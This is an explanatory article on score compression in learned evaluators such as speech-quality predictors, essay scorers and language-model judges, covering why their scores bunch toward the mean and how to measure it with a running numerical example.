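# Score compression in learned evaluators: why models trained on human ratings bunch their scores near the mean, and what can be done about it

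## What score compression is, in one worked example

A learned evaluator is a model trained on human ratings to score the quality of similar items, such as recordings of synthetic speech, photographs, school essays, translations or chatbot answers. Score compression means that the evaluator's scores vary much less than the human ratings or true quality they represent. On a scale from 1 to 5, people may use every step while the evaluator scores nearly every item between 2 and 4. In the extreme case, called mean collapse, the score is almost the same for every item and carries almost no information.

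Learned evaluators exist because human ratings are slow and expensive. The usual measure in speech research is the mean opinion score, which *MOS-Bench* (Huang, Cooper and Toda, 2024) defines as the average of ratings from multiple listeners, usually on a five-point scale. A listening test can take days. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (Kokkinis, Kakoulidis and colleagues, 2026) describes voice products at Samsung that change too often for such tests, and an audio language model trained on human ratings to flag the worst new versions before release. Academic researchers also increasingly rely on predicted opinion scores to compare systems for removing noise from recordings, according to *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026).

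Other fields have their own versions. In image aesthetics, a "crowd model", the term used in *Undertone* (2026), predicts the average rating from everyone who rated the images. Essay marking has a long line of such models, and *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes the familiar difficulty that two graders often give the same essay different marks. For text, public datasets include HelpSteer2, with human ratings of how helpful a chatbot's response is, and SummEval, with ratings of news summaries. An evaluator of chatbot answers can also serve as a reward model, which developers use to train a second model to produce answers that score highly. The second model learns from differences between scores, so if the scores don't differ, it has nothing to learn from. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) add two more uses in *Reference-Free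 Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*: picking the best of several answers, and routing a question to whichever model is likely to answer it best.

Developers generally collect items, ask several people to rate each one, average the ratings, and adjust the model until its outputs come close to those averages. They usually measure closeness by mean squared error, which is the squared difference between score and rating, averaged over all items. An error of two points therefore counts four times as much as an error of one. There are exceptions, such as the speech model that Huang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, which minimises the absolute difference instead. As Uto (2026) points out for essays in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, minimising squared error amounts to estimating the average rating one should expect given the essay, and much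 of the narrowing starts there.

### The running example

This example uses an invented set of speech clips rated on a 1-to-5 scale. A clip's true quality is the average rating it would get from an unlimited number of raters. Across the clips, true quality averages 3.

The variance of the clips' quality is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. The SD is measured in points on the rating scale. Suppose true quality has an SD of 0.8, and so a variance of 0.64. If the distribution is bell-shaped, about two thirds of the clips have a true quality between 2.2 and 3.8.

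Nobody can observe true quality directly. A listener may be strict or lenient, tired or attentive, so each rating differs from true quality by some error. We give this error an SD of 1.2, which is a variance of 1.44. When four listeners rate the same clip, their errors partly cancel in the average. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average error is a quarter of 1.44, or 0.36. Variances of independent quantities add (SDs do not), so with a true-quality variance of 0.64, the four-rater averages have a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 and an SD of 1.0.

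Uto models essay marks in the same way, as a true score plus rater error, and uses classical test theory's definition of reliability, which is the share of the variance in observed ratings that comes from true scores. Here reliability is 0.64 / 1.00 = 0.64, so roughly a third of the variance in the training data is rater error.

| Quantity | SD | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.8 | 0.64 |
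| Error of one rater | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Error of a four-rater average | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Four-rater average (the "human rating") | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Evaluator's score | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The numbers in this example are at the noisy end of the realistic range. Huang and colleagues computed the variance in listeners' ratings of the same clip for a range of speech datasets. The average was below 1 in most of them, and the highest was 1.28, for SOMOS, a collection of clips from 200 speech synthesis systems. Real ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a bell curve only approximates them.

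After training, the evaluator's scores average 3, like the human ratings, but have an SD of only 0.6. Their correlation with the ratings is also 0.6. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It doesn't depend on spread, so dividing all the scores by ten would leave it unchanged. The evaluator's correlation with true quality is higher, at 0.75, because true quality contains no rater noise. Even a perfect evaluator would reach a correlation of only 0.8 with these ratings, since the ceiling is the square root of their reliability, as Uto shows.

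A user who opens the results will notice the missing extremes first. About one clip in six has a human rating above 4, but only about one in twenty has a score above 4. The clips at the very top look worse still. To find the average score of clips with a given rating, start from the mean and multiply three things: the correlation, the SD of the scores divided by the SD of the ratings, and the distance of the rating from the mean. For a rating of 5 this gives

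3 + 0.6 × (0.6 / 1.0) × (5 − 3) = 3.72.

Clips that four people rated 5 get about 3.7 from the evaluator on average, and clips with a rating of 1 get about 2.3. Individual scores scatter around these averages with an SD of about 0.5, so one clip with a rating of 5 may get 4.2 and another 3.2. The pattern is general. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) derives it for ordinary linear regression, where predictions are systematically too low for high outcomes and too high for low outcomes.

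An early speech evaluator is quite similar to this invented one. In *MOSNet*, Lo, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 13,580 clips from a contest in voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another. Four listeners had rated each clip. The average ratings clustered around 3, and for about half of the clips the four ratings had a standard deviation above 1. The network was trained to minimise squared error. Its best version correlated 0.64 with the ratings of individual clips, and its scores fell mostly between 1.5 and 3.5. Lo and colleagues called this a common limitation of squared error when the ratings follow a bell curve, and left other training objectives to future work.

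### Three patterns that look alike in a histogram

People use the phrase "score compression" for rather different things. Kokkinis and colleagues apply it to their audio model before training on ratings, when it gave consistently high scores, above 4.5, that had almost no correlation with human judgment. In *You're Hired* (2026) it refers to a language model that interviewed ten candidate models and gave every one of them 9 or 9.5 out of 10, despite visible differences in the quality of their answers. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, mean a reduced spread. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns scores directly instead of writing text, to rate how funny 1,500 edited headlines were. Some 59% of its scores fell in the middle fifth of the scale, against 20% of the average human ratings. (On summaries, the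 same model's scores spread slightly wider than the human ones, so compression need not be a fixed trait of a model.)

All of these produce a tall, narrow histogram. A histogram shows how many items got each score but not which items, and whether the evaluator is useful depends on which items got which scores.

A scatter plot can reveal score compression. In 2024 Huang and colleagues plotted predicted against true opinion scores for several combinations of model and test set. A perfect evaluator would put every point on the diagonal. In one of their plots, the points lie far from the diagonal but along an upward slope, so the predictions are wrong but better clips still tend to get higher scores. In another, the points are close to the diagonal but show no slope, because the model predicts similar scores for every clip, however listeners rated it.

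An uninformative model can have a smaller squared error than an informative one. In the running example, a model that answers 3 for every clip has a mean squared error of 1.00, the variance of the ratings. The evaluator described above does better, at 0.64. But subtracting one point from each of its scores raises its error to 1.64 without changing the order of the clips, and anyone who looks only at squared error will then prefer the model that answers 3 every time.

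The speech evaluator ProxyMOS compresses its scores but still ranks speech sources in much the same order as listeners do. Trokunov, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyMOS*, trained it on the combined scores of four older evaluators, without new human ratings, and tested it on Russian speech from 38 sources. Listeners gave natural recordings 4.45 and the worst synthesis system 1.61, while ProxyMOS gave them 3.99 and 2.48. The gap shrank from 2.8 points to 1.5, although the average scores for the 38 sources still correlated at 0.95 with the human averages. Some of the difference at the bottom may come from the scale, since these listeners could go down to 0 and the rating data used to combine the older evaluators stops at 1, but that cannot explain why ProxyMOS scored natural recordings lower than listeners did.

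The ranking is also less reliable than you would expect from 0.95. Listeners gave the five best sources a range of scores, but ProxyMOS could not tell those sources apart. It gave its highest average score, 4.07, to an audio codec that listeners ranked sixth. This is a loss of discriminative power, the ability to tell better items from worse ones, especially when they are close in quality. An evaluator can discriminate well across the whole range of quality but poorly among the best items.

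Essay marking is a milder case. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a language model marked 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test on a scale from 0 to 5, and 78.6% of its marks fell between 2.5 and 4.0. When the marks were grouped into low, medium and high, the model put only two essays in the group opposite their official one, high instead of low or low instead of high. But it put only 57.6% of the officially low essays in the low group and placed the rest higher.

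Trokunov and colleagues also ran eight older speech evaluators on their test data. The raw scores of one, HuBERT-MOS, fell in a narrow band and had practically zero correlation with human ratings on both test sets. The model probably picked up nothing in these recordings that bears on quality, which would explain both results. Trokunov and colleagues instead attribute the missing correlation to the narrow band, but it is hard to see how the band could cause it by itself, because correlation doesn't depend on spread, and ProxyMOS's scores are narrow too. The cause matters for repair, since multiplying the scores by a constant could widen the band to any width but would leave the correlation at practically zero.

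Language models that score answers in whole numbers tend to give different answers the same score. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve models score pairs of answers, rating each answer separately from 1 to 5, and checked whether the answer GPT-4 preferred got the higher score. With Llama 70B, it did in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises that figure to 92.6%, so the model gave both answers the same score in more than 40% of pairs. Selene 70B, which was trained specifically for judging, also tied often, with 50.0% of pairs correct, or 93.8% counting ties. On a scale from 1 to 10, Llama tied less often and ranked 61.2% of pairs correctly, but the share it ranked incorrectly also rose, from 7.4% to 11.7%.

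Scores can repeat often and still be widely spread. If the running example's scores are rounded to whole numbers, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs tie, but the SD rises from 0.60 to about 0.66 because every 3.6 becomes a 4. Someone who tracked only the spread would record an improvement, even though the evaluator had lost much of its ability to separate similar clips. In this case the finer order existed before the rounding. With a language model, it may survive in the probabilities the model assigns to each possible number.

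The remaining case, narrow scores in roughly the right order, is the hardest to judge because those scores may be exactly what the evaluator should give. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) gives an example in which people rate every item either 0 or 1, and a model picks the right rating 80% of the time. If the model answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to about 0.16 with no new information. Scores nearer the middle therefore reduce the error when a model is often wrong. But the histogram looks much the same when a model's scores are closer to the middle than its information warrants, or when the model has less information than the items offer. If four people give a clip 5 and the evaluator gives it 3.7, the histogram doesn't show how much of the 1.3-point gap is warranted and how much is a defect that someone could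 repair.

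## Why training on human ratings narrows the scores

An evaluator that minimises squared error learns to give each item the average rating of the items it cannot distinguish from that one. Averages vary less than individual ratings, so the scores are less spread out than the ratings even when training works correctly. Noisy recordings, small training sets, a shortage of very good and very bad items, and the habits of human raters can narrow the scores further. This narrowing is appropriate where these factors limit what the evaluator can detect. Sometimes, though, they narrow the scores more than the evaluator's information warrants, and a developer can correct that.

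### The best score is an average

Suppose a model cannot tell four clips apart, and listeners rated them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The model has to give all four the same score. If it gives 4, the squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If it gives 5, which one of the clips did earn, the average rises to 1.5. In general, the average squared error of a score c for a given input is

variance of the ratings for that input + (c − average rating for that input)²

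The variance stays the same whatever c is, and the squared difference disappears only when c equals the average.

Now add four more clips, which the model can tell from the first four but not from each other, with ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their best score is 2. The eight ratings run from 1 to 5 and have a variance of 1.5, while the eight scores are all 2 or 4 and have a variance of 1. The missing 0.5 is the variance of the ratings among clips that share a score. Statisticians call this the law of total variance:

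variance of ratings = variance of the best scores + average variance of ratings among items with the same input

Variance cannot be negative, so the best possible scores never vary more than the ratings, and they vary less unless the input determines the rating exactly. This applies to any model, from a linear model to a large neural network, although real models only approximate the best possible scores.

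In the running example the equation reads 1.00 = 0.36 + 0.64. The 0.64 that the evaluator misses has two parts: 0.36 is the error of the four listeners, and 0.28 is real differences in quality that the evaluator does not pick up. (That the listeners' error and the evaluator's scores both have a variance of 0.36 is a coincidence.)

### How far extreme items move toward the middle

The response slope is the slope of the line that predicts scores from ratings. To find it, divide the covariance of scores and ratings by the variance of the ratings. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.) When the scores are the best possible, the leftover error, rating minus score, has no correlation with the score. If it had one, stretching or squeezing all the scores a little would reduce the error, and they would not have been the best. The covariance of scores and ratings therefore equals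 the variance of the scores, and

response slope = variance of scores / variance of ratings = R²

R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the scores explain. In the running example it is 0.36, so clips rated 5, two points above the mean, get scores that average only 0.72 points above the mean.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* derives the same formula and checks it on simulated data. With two or five predictors and two levels of noise, the expected R² values were 0.67, 0.83, 0.33 and 0.56, and the average slopes over 500 repetitions were within 0.01 of them. The slopes were almost the same with 200 data points as with 500. With two predictors, doubling the SD of the noise halved the slope. The paper calls this slope the "calibration slope", a term more often used for the slope of outcomes regressed on predictions. It also proposes a regression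 that forces the slope to 1, but this increases the squared error.

The opposite line predicts ratings from scores. Its slope, the calibration slope, is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores. For the best possible scores those two numbers are equal, so the slope is 1. Clips rated 5 get an average score of 3.72, but clips scored 3.72 also have an average rating of 3.72. A reader who sees a score of 4.2 can likewise expect an average rating of 4.2. Every evaluator with imperfect information has a response slope below 1, so such a slope doesn't by itself indicate a defect. A calibration slope above 1 does, because stretching the scores would bring them closer to the ratings.

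### Quality that the input does not reveal

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) shows how uncertainty narrows predictions. The paper studies forecasting, but the mechanism is the same for ratings. Yu and colleagues gave three models a sequence that jumps between 0 and 1. When the jumps followed a regular pattern, the three forecasts were similar. When each step was random, with even odds, TimesFM, whose training loss is squared error, moved toward the mean of 0.5, a value that never occurs in the sequence. Chronos-Bolt, whose loss is based on absolute error, moved toward the median, which for an even split can be anything between 0 and 1. Chronos, which learned to assign a probability to each possible value, predicted either 0 or 1. The more randomness Yu and colleagues added to the pattern, the further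 the TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt forecasts moved from 0 and 1 toward the middle.

Chronos's forecasts look more like the data than a constant 0.5 does, but their squared error is twice as large. Which is better depends on what the forecast is for.

An evaluator's uncertainty comes from whatever affects the ratings but is missing from its input. For example, a speech evaluator that receives the audio without the text cannot detect that a synthesiser read out the wrong name, though listeners who know the text will mark it down. Training on more clips of the same kind will not supply the missing information, but a richer input might, and the scores would then widen without any rescaling. If the evaluator could detect everything that affects quality, its scores would have the same SD as true quality, 0.8, still below the human ratings' SD of 1.0.

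### Noisy inputs

Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, studied the same narrowing in astronomy, where models estimate properties of stars from measurements of their light. In the simplest case a single feature determines the quantity of interest, but the instrument measures the feature with some error. A least-squares line through such data comes out too flat:

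fitted slope = true slope / (1 + (noise SD / signal SD)²)

Here the signal SD is the standard deviation of the clean feature across stars. The noise spreads the points sideways without changing their heights, so the best-fit line is less steep. The slope shrinks by 1% when the noise SD is a tenth of the signal SD, by 10% when it is a third, and by half when the two are equal.

The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more data of the same quality cannot help. The loss is larger for curved relationships. With noise at a tenth of the signal, Ting puts it at about 4% when the quantity depends on the square of the feature and 8% when it depends on the cube. Having many features helps if they all reflect the same underlying property, because their errors partly cancel, but not if each contributes something separate. Ting expects the same effect in neural networks but concludes that nobody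 can predict its size from a formula.

An evaluator that measured each clip's true quality directly, with an error of about 0.7 points, would produce scores with the same spread and accuracy as those in the running example.

Ting treats the flattening as a bias to correct, which is right when the goal is to find the physical law behind the data. An evaluator usually doesn't need the correction. If the recordings it will score are as noisy as the ones it learned from, the flatter line gives the smallest error, because noise limits how much the input reveals about quality. Steepening the line would make the scores worse. The flattening becomes a problem when the training inputs are noisier than the inputs in use. Suppose an evaluator learned from phone recordings in which noise and signal were equal, and is then applied to clean studio recordings. It still uses half the true slope, so its scores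 are spread half as widely as they should be, and its calibration slope is 2.

### Noisy ratings

Rating noise that averages out to zero and is unrelated to the item mostly doesn't explain compression, though people often blame it. The model estimates the average rating for each item, and this kind of noise cancels in that average. Given enough data, an evaluator trained on one noisy rating per item would produce the same scores as one trained on perfect ratings.

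What changes is the yardstick. Here is the running example with different numbers of raters per clip, assuming plenty of training data:

| Raters per clip | SD of ratings | SD of best scores | SD ratio | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The SD ratio is the standard deviation (SD) of the scores divided by the SD of the ratings. The same scores would therefore look severely compressed when compared with single ratings, but only mildly compressed when compared with the average ratings of a large panel of listeners.

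Ting's analysis supports this. Noise in the labels (the values the model learns to predict) does not appear in the formula for the fitted slope. It only makes the estimate of the slope less precise, which a larger sample can offset. In Ting's simulations, which varied the noise in both the labels and the inputs, only input noise flattened the line.

Psychologists had a version of this idea a century ago. In the 1920s Truman Kelley, who worked on educational testing, gave a formula for estimating someone's true score from the score they got on a test:

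estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

For a clip that four listeners rated 5 on average, this gives 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 3 = 4.28. Clips that average 5 tend to be very good and to have drawn generous listeners. With one listener, the reliability falls to 0.31, and the estimated true quality of a clip rated 5 is only about 3.6.

Kelley's formula splits the 1.3-point gap between a human rating of 5 and the evaluator's average of 3.72 into two parts. About 0.7 points come from which listeners happened to rate the clip, and no evaluator could or should reproduce that luck. The other 0.6 or so come from real quality that this evaluator does not detect, so a better model could close some of that part. The evaluator's calibration slope is 1, so none of the gap comes from how its scores are scaled.

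### Small training sets and cautious fitting

With limited data, noisy ratings do narrow the scores, but indirectly. An evaluator might compute its score as a weighted sum of 100 independent, equally informative features and learn the weights from 1,000 clips. Chance patterns in those clips disturb every weight, so plain least squares gives new clips scores with an SD of about 0.66 instead of 0.60. Overfitting therefore makes the scores too wide for the information they carry.

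Developers guard against overfitting with regularisation, most often a penalty on large weights, which pulls all the scores toward the mean. In this example, the penalty that gives the smallest error on new clips reduces the SD to about 0.55. If each training clip has one rater instead of four, the chance patterns are stronger, the best penalty is heavier, and the SD falls to about 0.49. The evaluator has learned less, so its scores should be narrower, and its calibration slope is still close to 1. The scores become too narrow only when the penalty is heavier than the best one.

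Ridge regression's penalty on squared weights has the same mathematical form as noise in the inputs. In Ting's equation for several features, the variance of the noise appears where ridge regression has its penalty.

Stopping training early can have a similar effect. Developers often start from a model that gives nearly the same score to everything, and training then moves the scores apart. Suppose each pass through the data closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the best weights. After ten passes the weights have covered 65% of the distance, so the scores have an SD of 0.39 where 0.60 would be warranted, and the calibration slope is about 1.5. In this simple case the clips are already in the right order, and multiplying each score's distance from the mean by 1.5 would restore the spread. In a real network some features take much longer to learn than others, so stopping early can lose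 information as well as spread.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much cautious fitting narrows a given evaluator's scores. A developer can find out by training the model for longer or weakening the penalty, then checking the calibration slope on clips the model has not seen.

### Few examples at the extremes

Most rating datasets contain few items at the top and bottom of the scale, which contributes to the lack of extreme scores in two ways. First, if a clip sounds like a 4.7 but the evaluator's impression is uncertain, the clip is more likely to be an overestimated 4.2 than an underestimated 5, because there are more clips around 4.2. A model trained to minimize squared error therefore scores the clip below 4.7, which is the right adjustment if future clips come from the same mix. Second, a model that has seen only ten excellent clips may not have learned what makes a clip excellent. With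 more examples, it would learn this.

The best available attempt to separate these causes comes from weather research. In *Digital Typhoon Dataset V3*, Kitamoto, Le Louarn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the central pressure of typhoons from satellite images, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. They trained it 47 times, each time holding out two consecutive years for testing. In all 47 runs, the network underestimated the strength of strong typhoons and overestimated that of weak ones. Below 920 hectopascals (hPa), where less than 1% of the images fall, the average error grew to more than 10 hPa in the most extreme cases. Kitamoto and colleagues list three possible reasons, which can all operate at once: the lack of strong typhoons, the pull of squared error toward the mean, and the limited information in a single image.

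They then tried to remove the effect of scarcity by giving rare pressures more weight in training. They grouped the storms into 10 hPa bins and weighted each bin in inverse proportion to its number of images, both in the loss and in how often the network saw an image. The bias at low pressures shrank but kept its shape, and the root mean squared error over all storms rose from 6.56 to 8.59 hPa. Much milder weights raised the error only to 7.04 hPa but reduced the bias for strong storms by less. Applying the weights only in the loss removed more of the bias than applying them in both places, particularly below 940 hPa, with an overall error of 8.42 hPa.

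Weighting did not remove most of the bias, so scarcity is probably not the whole explanation. Kitamoto and colleagues note that this does not establish what causes the rest. Limited information in the images is a plausible cause, because no weighting can add information to an image. The rise in overall error is also consistent with this. Weighting makes the network behave as though violent typhoons were common, which pushes its estimates for ambiguous storms toward the extremes, even though most of those storms are ordinary. The weighting was motivated by a loss called Balanced MSE but uses different mathematics.

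Ting's simulations show that compression does not require extreme values to be scarce either. The true values were spread evenly over the whole range and the labels were perfect, but the response slope was still 0.5 when the noise was as large as the signal.

### The ends of the scale

At the ends of a scale, ratings can err in only one direction. If listeners would on average rate a clip 5 on a scale that stops at 5, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, those who would have gone higher have to give it a 5. The lower ratings are unaffected, so the average comes out at about 4.5. This may partly explain why even recordings of real people seldom get a perfect average. In the Russian listening test of ProxyMOS, they averaged 4.45.

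An evaluator trained on such ratings will correctly predict 4.5 for the best clips. The ratings were already compressed before training, so comparing the evaluator's scores with them cannot reveal the compression. The compression also makes the best clips harder to tell apart. Two clips that listeners would place at 5 and 5.5, if the scale allowed it, differ by only about 0.2 in their average ratings, and the evaluator has to learn to tell them apart using that smaller difference.

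### Listeners adjust to what else they hear

Listeners also tend to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the clips are, which speech researchers call range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this bias in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. The original listening test, BVCC, covered 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesisers and voice converters from more than a decade of research. Cooper and Yamagishi repeated the test with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources, using different listeners each time.

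In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s, and the score of one system from 2011 fell by 1.28 points. High ratings were still more common than low ones, so listeners still had some sense of absolute quality. But they told more of the systems apart. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11, the number with a statistically significant difference rose from 2 to 25. The order of the systems also changed, and their average scores in the two tests had a correlation of only 0.42.

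So ratings from a test with a wide range of quality are already compressed at the top before an evaluator is trained on them. An evaluator could reproduce the BVCC ratings perfectly and still hardly separate the best systems. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that participants in a contest to predict these ratings had little trouble with bad clips but more with middling and good ones. Range-equalising bias and the small differences between good systems may both contribute to this.

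Pooling ratings from several tests can also narrow the scores. Suppose the same kind of clip is rated 4.3 in a wide test and 3.0 in a narrow one. A model that does not know which test a rating came from will predict about 3.65. In this respect, a clip's true quality depends on the test it is in. Hiring more listeners for each test does not help, because the shift affects all the listeners in a test alike and does not average out.

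The same bias can make an evaluator look compressed when it isn't. If the evaluator learned from a test of systems of widely varying quality and is then checked against a new test of similar, high-quality systems, the new listeners will have spread their ratings over the scale, and the evaluator's scores will look narrow in comparison. Published ratings of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser, show how large such shifts might be. Its average fell from 4.53 in the original 2018 paper to 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that listeners, sentences and training data differed between these studies, so the fall is at most suggestive.

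### Language models that score from instructions alone

Language models can bunch their scores even without being fitted to ratings for the task. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* using the Clock Drawing Test, a quick screening for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang and colleagues took 597 drawings from a long-running US study of older people, 100 for each score except 0, which had only 97. They gave each drawing to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with a description of the six score levels. For comparison, they trained several image networks on other drawings from the same study.

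Among the four language models, GPT-5 came closest to the human scores. Of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, it gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 that humans scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4, and Gemini gave only 3 a score of 5. Yet 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the human score, about the same as the best image network's 91%, so this percentage alone would have hidden the compression.

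Some of this is again due to the end of the scale, since any error on a drawing worth 0 has to be upward. But the image network faced the same limits and erred toward the middle less often, on 25.6% of the drawings compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The two models' response slopes (which Zhang and colleagues, too, call calibration slopes) differed by 0.049, a small but statistically significant difference.

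GPT-5's scores only partly support Zhang and colleagues' argument that it can recognise extreme drawings but avoids giving extreme scores. They point out that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, so it was able to use the top score. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one. If GPT-5 recognised the best drawings and was just sparing with its 5s, those 5s should have gone mainly to the best drawings. Going by these numbers, it could not tell a 4 from a 5, at least by the human scorers' standard. Their explanation fits the bottom of the scale better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2 that deserved a 1, so it did separate the two groups but put the cutoff in the wrong place.

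When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored example drawings to the prompt, five for each level, the share of true 5s that GPT-5 recognised rose from 22% to 52%, and the share of true 0s rose from 35% to 41%. This suggests that GPT-5 had missed some of the 5s because it applied a different standard for what counts as a 5. To test whether medical language made the model cautious, they also presented the task as a plain assessment of image quality, and the share of true 5s it recognised fell to 5%.

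Nobody knows why these models favour the middle. Squared error does not obviously explain it, because language models are trained to predict the next word and, in this experiment, gave the answer to which they assigned the highest probability. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way chose one of the extremes when it was uncertain. However, uncertainty about a drawing is seldom an even split between 0 and 5. If a model assigns probabilities of 30% to a 3, 40% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, it will answer 4, and it will answer 5 only when the evidence for a 5 is strong. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the models learned a human dislike of extreme ratings when developers trained them on people's preferences, but they did not test this.

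Some large errors by language-model judges are not compression. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open-weight language models rate 1,500 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 1 to 10, and compared the results with the human reviewers' average ratings. Without guidelines, the typical error was between 3.1 and 3.9 points, depending on the model. With the official reviewer guidelines of another conference, NeurIPS, it fell to between 2.1 and 2.7. But the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for language research, made one of the three models slightly worse.

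Li and colleagues also tried a strict checklist, in which the model added a point for each of ten virtues, subtracted one for each of ten flaws, and converted the total to the 1-to-10 scale. This raised the error to around 4 points or more.

Errors this large cannot come from bunching around the human average. If a judge gave every paper that average, its typical error would equal the standard deviation of the human ratings. That is very probably well below 3 when each rating is an average over several reviewers on a 10-point scale. The models' scores must have been too high or too low as a group, or widely scattered, and spreading them out further would have increased the error.

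## Measuring how compressed an evaluator is

To measure compression, a developer needs human ratings and evaluator scores, on the same scale, for items the evaluator was not trained on. To see what each measurement detects, suppose the developer makes two altered versions of the evaluator from the running example. One halves every score's distance from 3, so that a 4 becomes 3.5 and the SD falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The other stretches the original scores until their SD is 1.0, like that of the ratings. The three sets of scores differ only in scale, so they carry the same information. They all put the clips in the same order and correlate 0.6 with the ratings.

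### Histogram and middle band

The quickest check is to plot histograms of the evaluator's scores and the human ratings on the same axis. *MAGIC* (2025) does this for essays from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Marks from the language model Gemma 3 12B clustered near the mean, while those from human markers covered the full range.

The share of scores in the middle fifth of the scale summarizes the histogram in one number. On a scale from 1 to 5, the middle fifth runs from 2.6 to 3.4. In the running example, 31% of the human ratings fall in this range, compared with 50% of the original evaluator's scores and 82% of the halved evaluator's.

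The band detects compression only if the scores are centred on it. If one point is added to all the halved evaluator's scores, just 2% remain in the band, though their spread is unchanged. Agrawal and Mamidi report a real case. Besides Jev, they tested Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, on news summaries. About 17% of Decider's scores fell in the middle fifth of the scale, close to the 18% of human averages that did. But Decider's scores were more compressed, with 0.19 of the scale between their 10th and 90th percentiles, compared with 0.34 for the human averages. The band doesn't show this because Decider's scores were bunched elsewhere on the scale.

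### SD ratio

The SD ratio is the SD of the scores divided by the SD of the ratings, so it does not depend on where the scores are centred. It is 0.6 for the original evaluator, 0.3 for the halved one, 1.0 for the stretched one and 0.62 for Decider's summary scores. The ratio also does not depend on which items got which scores, so random numbers with the same SD as the ratings would have a ratio of 1.0. Nor does it show what value to aim for.

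### The two slopes

The response slope brings in the order of the items:

response slope = correlation × SD ratio

The slope is 0.36 for the original evaluator, 0.18 for the halved one and 0.60 for the stretched one. A low slope can mean that the evaluator's scores carry little information about the ratings, that they are scaled too narrowly, or both. An evaluator whose scores spread as widely as the ratings but have a correlation of only 0.36 with them would also have a slope of 0.36, and widening its scores would be a mistake.

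The calibration slope uses the same two numbers but divides them:

calibration slope = correlation / SD ratio

The slope of a regression of human ratings on the evaluator's scores is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 for the original evaluator, 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for the halved one and 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 for the stretched one. When the halved evaluator scores two clips one point apart, their ratings differ by two points on average, so its scores understate the average difference in ratings. The stretched evaluator's scores overstate it, because a one-point gap in scores corresponds to an average difference of 0.6 points in ratings.

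The two slopes multiply to the squared correlation, as the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows with data on women's height and weight, which correlate at 0.41. Women who are two SDs above average on either measure are, on average, only 0.82 SDs above average on the other. Both lines are shallow even though neither height nor weight is compressed.

The benchmark for the SD ratio follows from the formula for the calibration slope. If the slope is 1, then

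SD ratio = correlation with the ratings

The original evaluator's SD ratio of 0.6 is therefore not a defect, because its correlation is also 0.6. The halved evaluator has the same correlation but an SD ratio of 0.3, so it is over-shrunk, and doubling each score's distance from 3 would repair it. Comparing the SD ratio with the correlation is a quick way to distinguish narrowing justified by uncertainty from excess narrowing.

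An evaluator can have a calibration slope of 1 and still be close to worthless, as it would be if its SD ratio and correlation were both 0.1. The slope estimate also becomes unreliable when the scores hardly vary. With 300 clips, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.85 to 1.15 for the original evaluator, but from about −0.1 to 2.1 for the nearly worthless one.

### Average score for each rating

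Compression is often worse at one end of the scale, which a single slope can't show. Grouping the items by human rating and averaging the evaluator's scores in each group reveals whether this is happening. For the original evaluator, the averages rise in even steps of 0.36, so the response slope describes the whole scale well. If the averages stopped rising at a human rating of 4, the evaluator would not be separating good clips from excellent ones.

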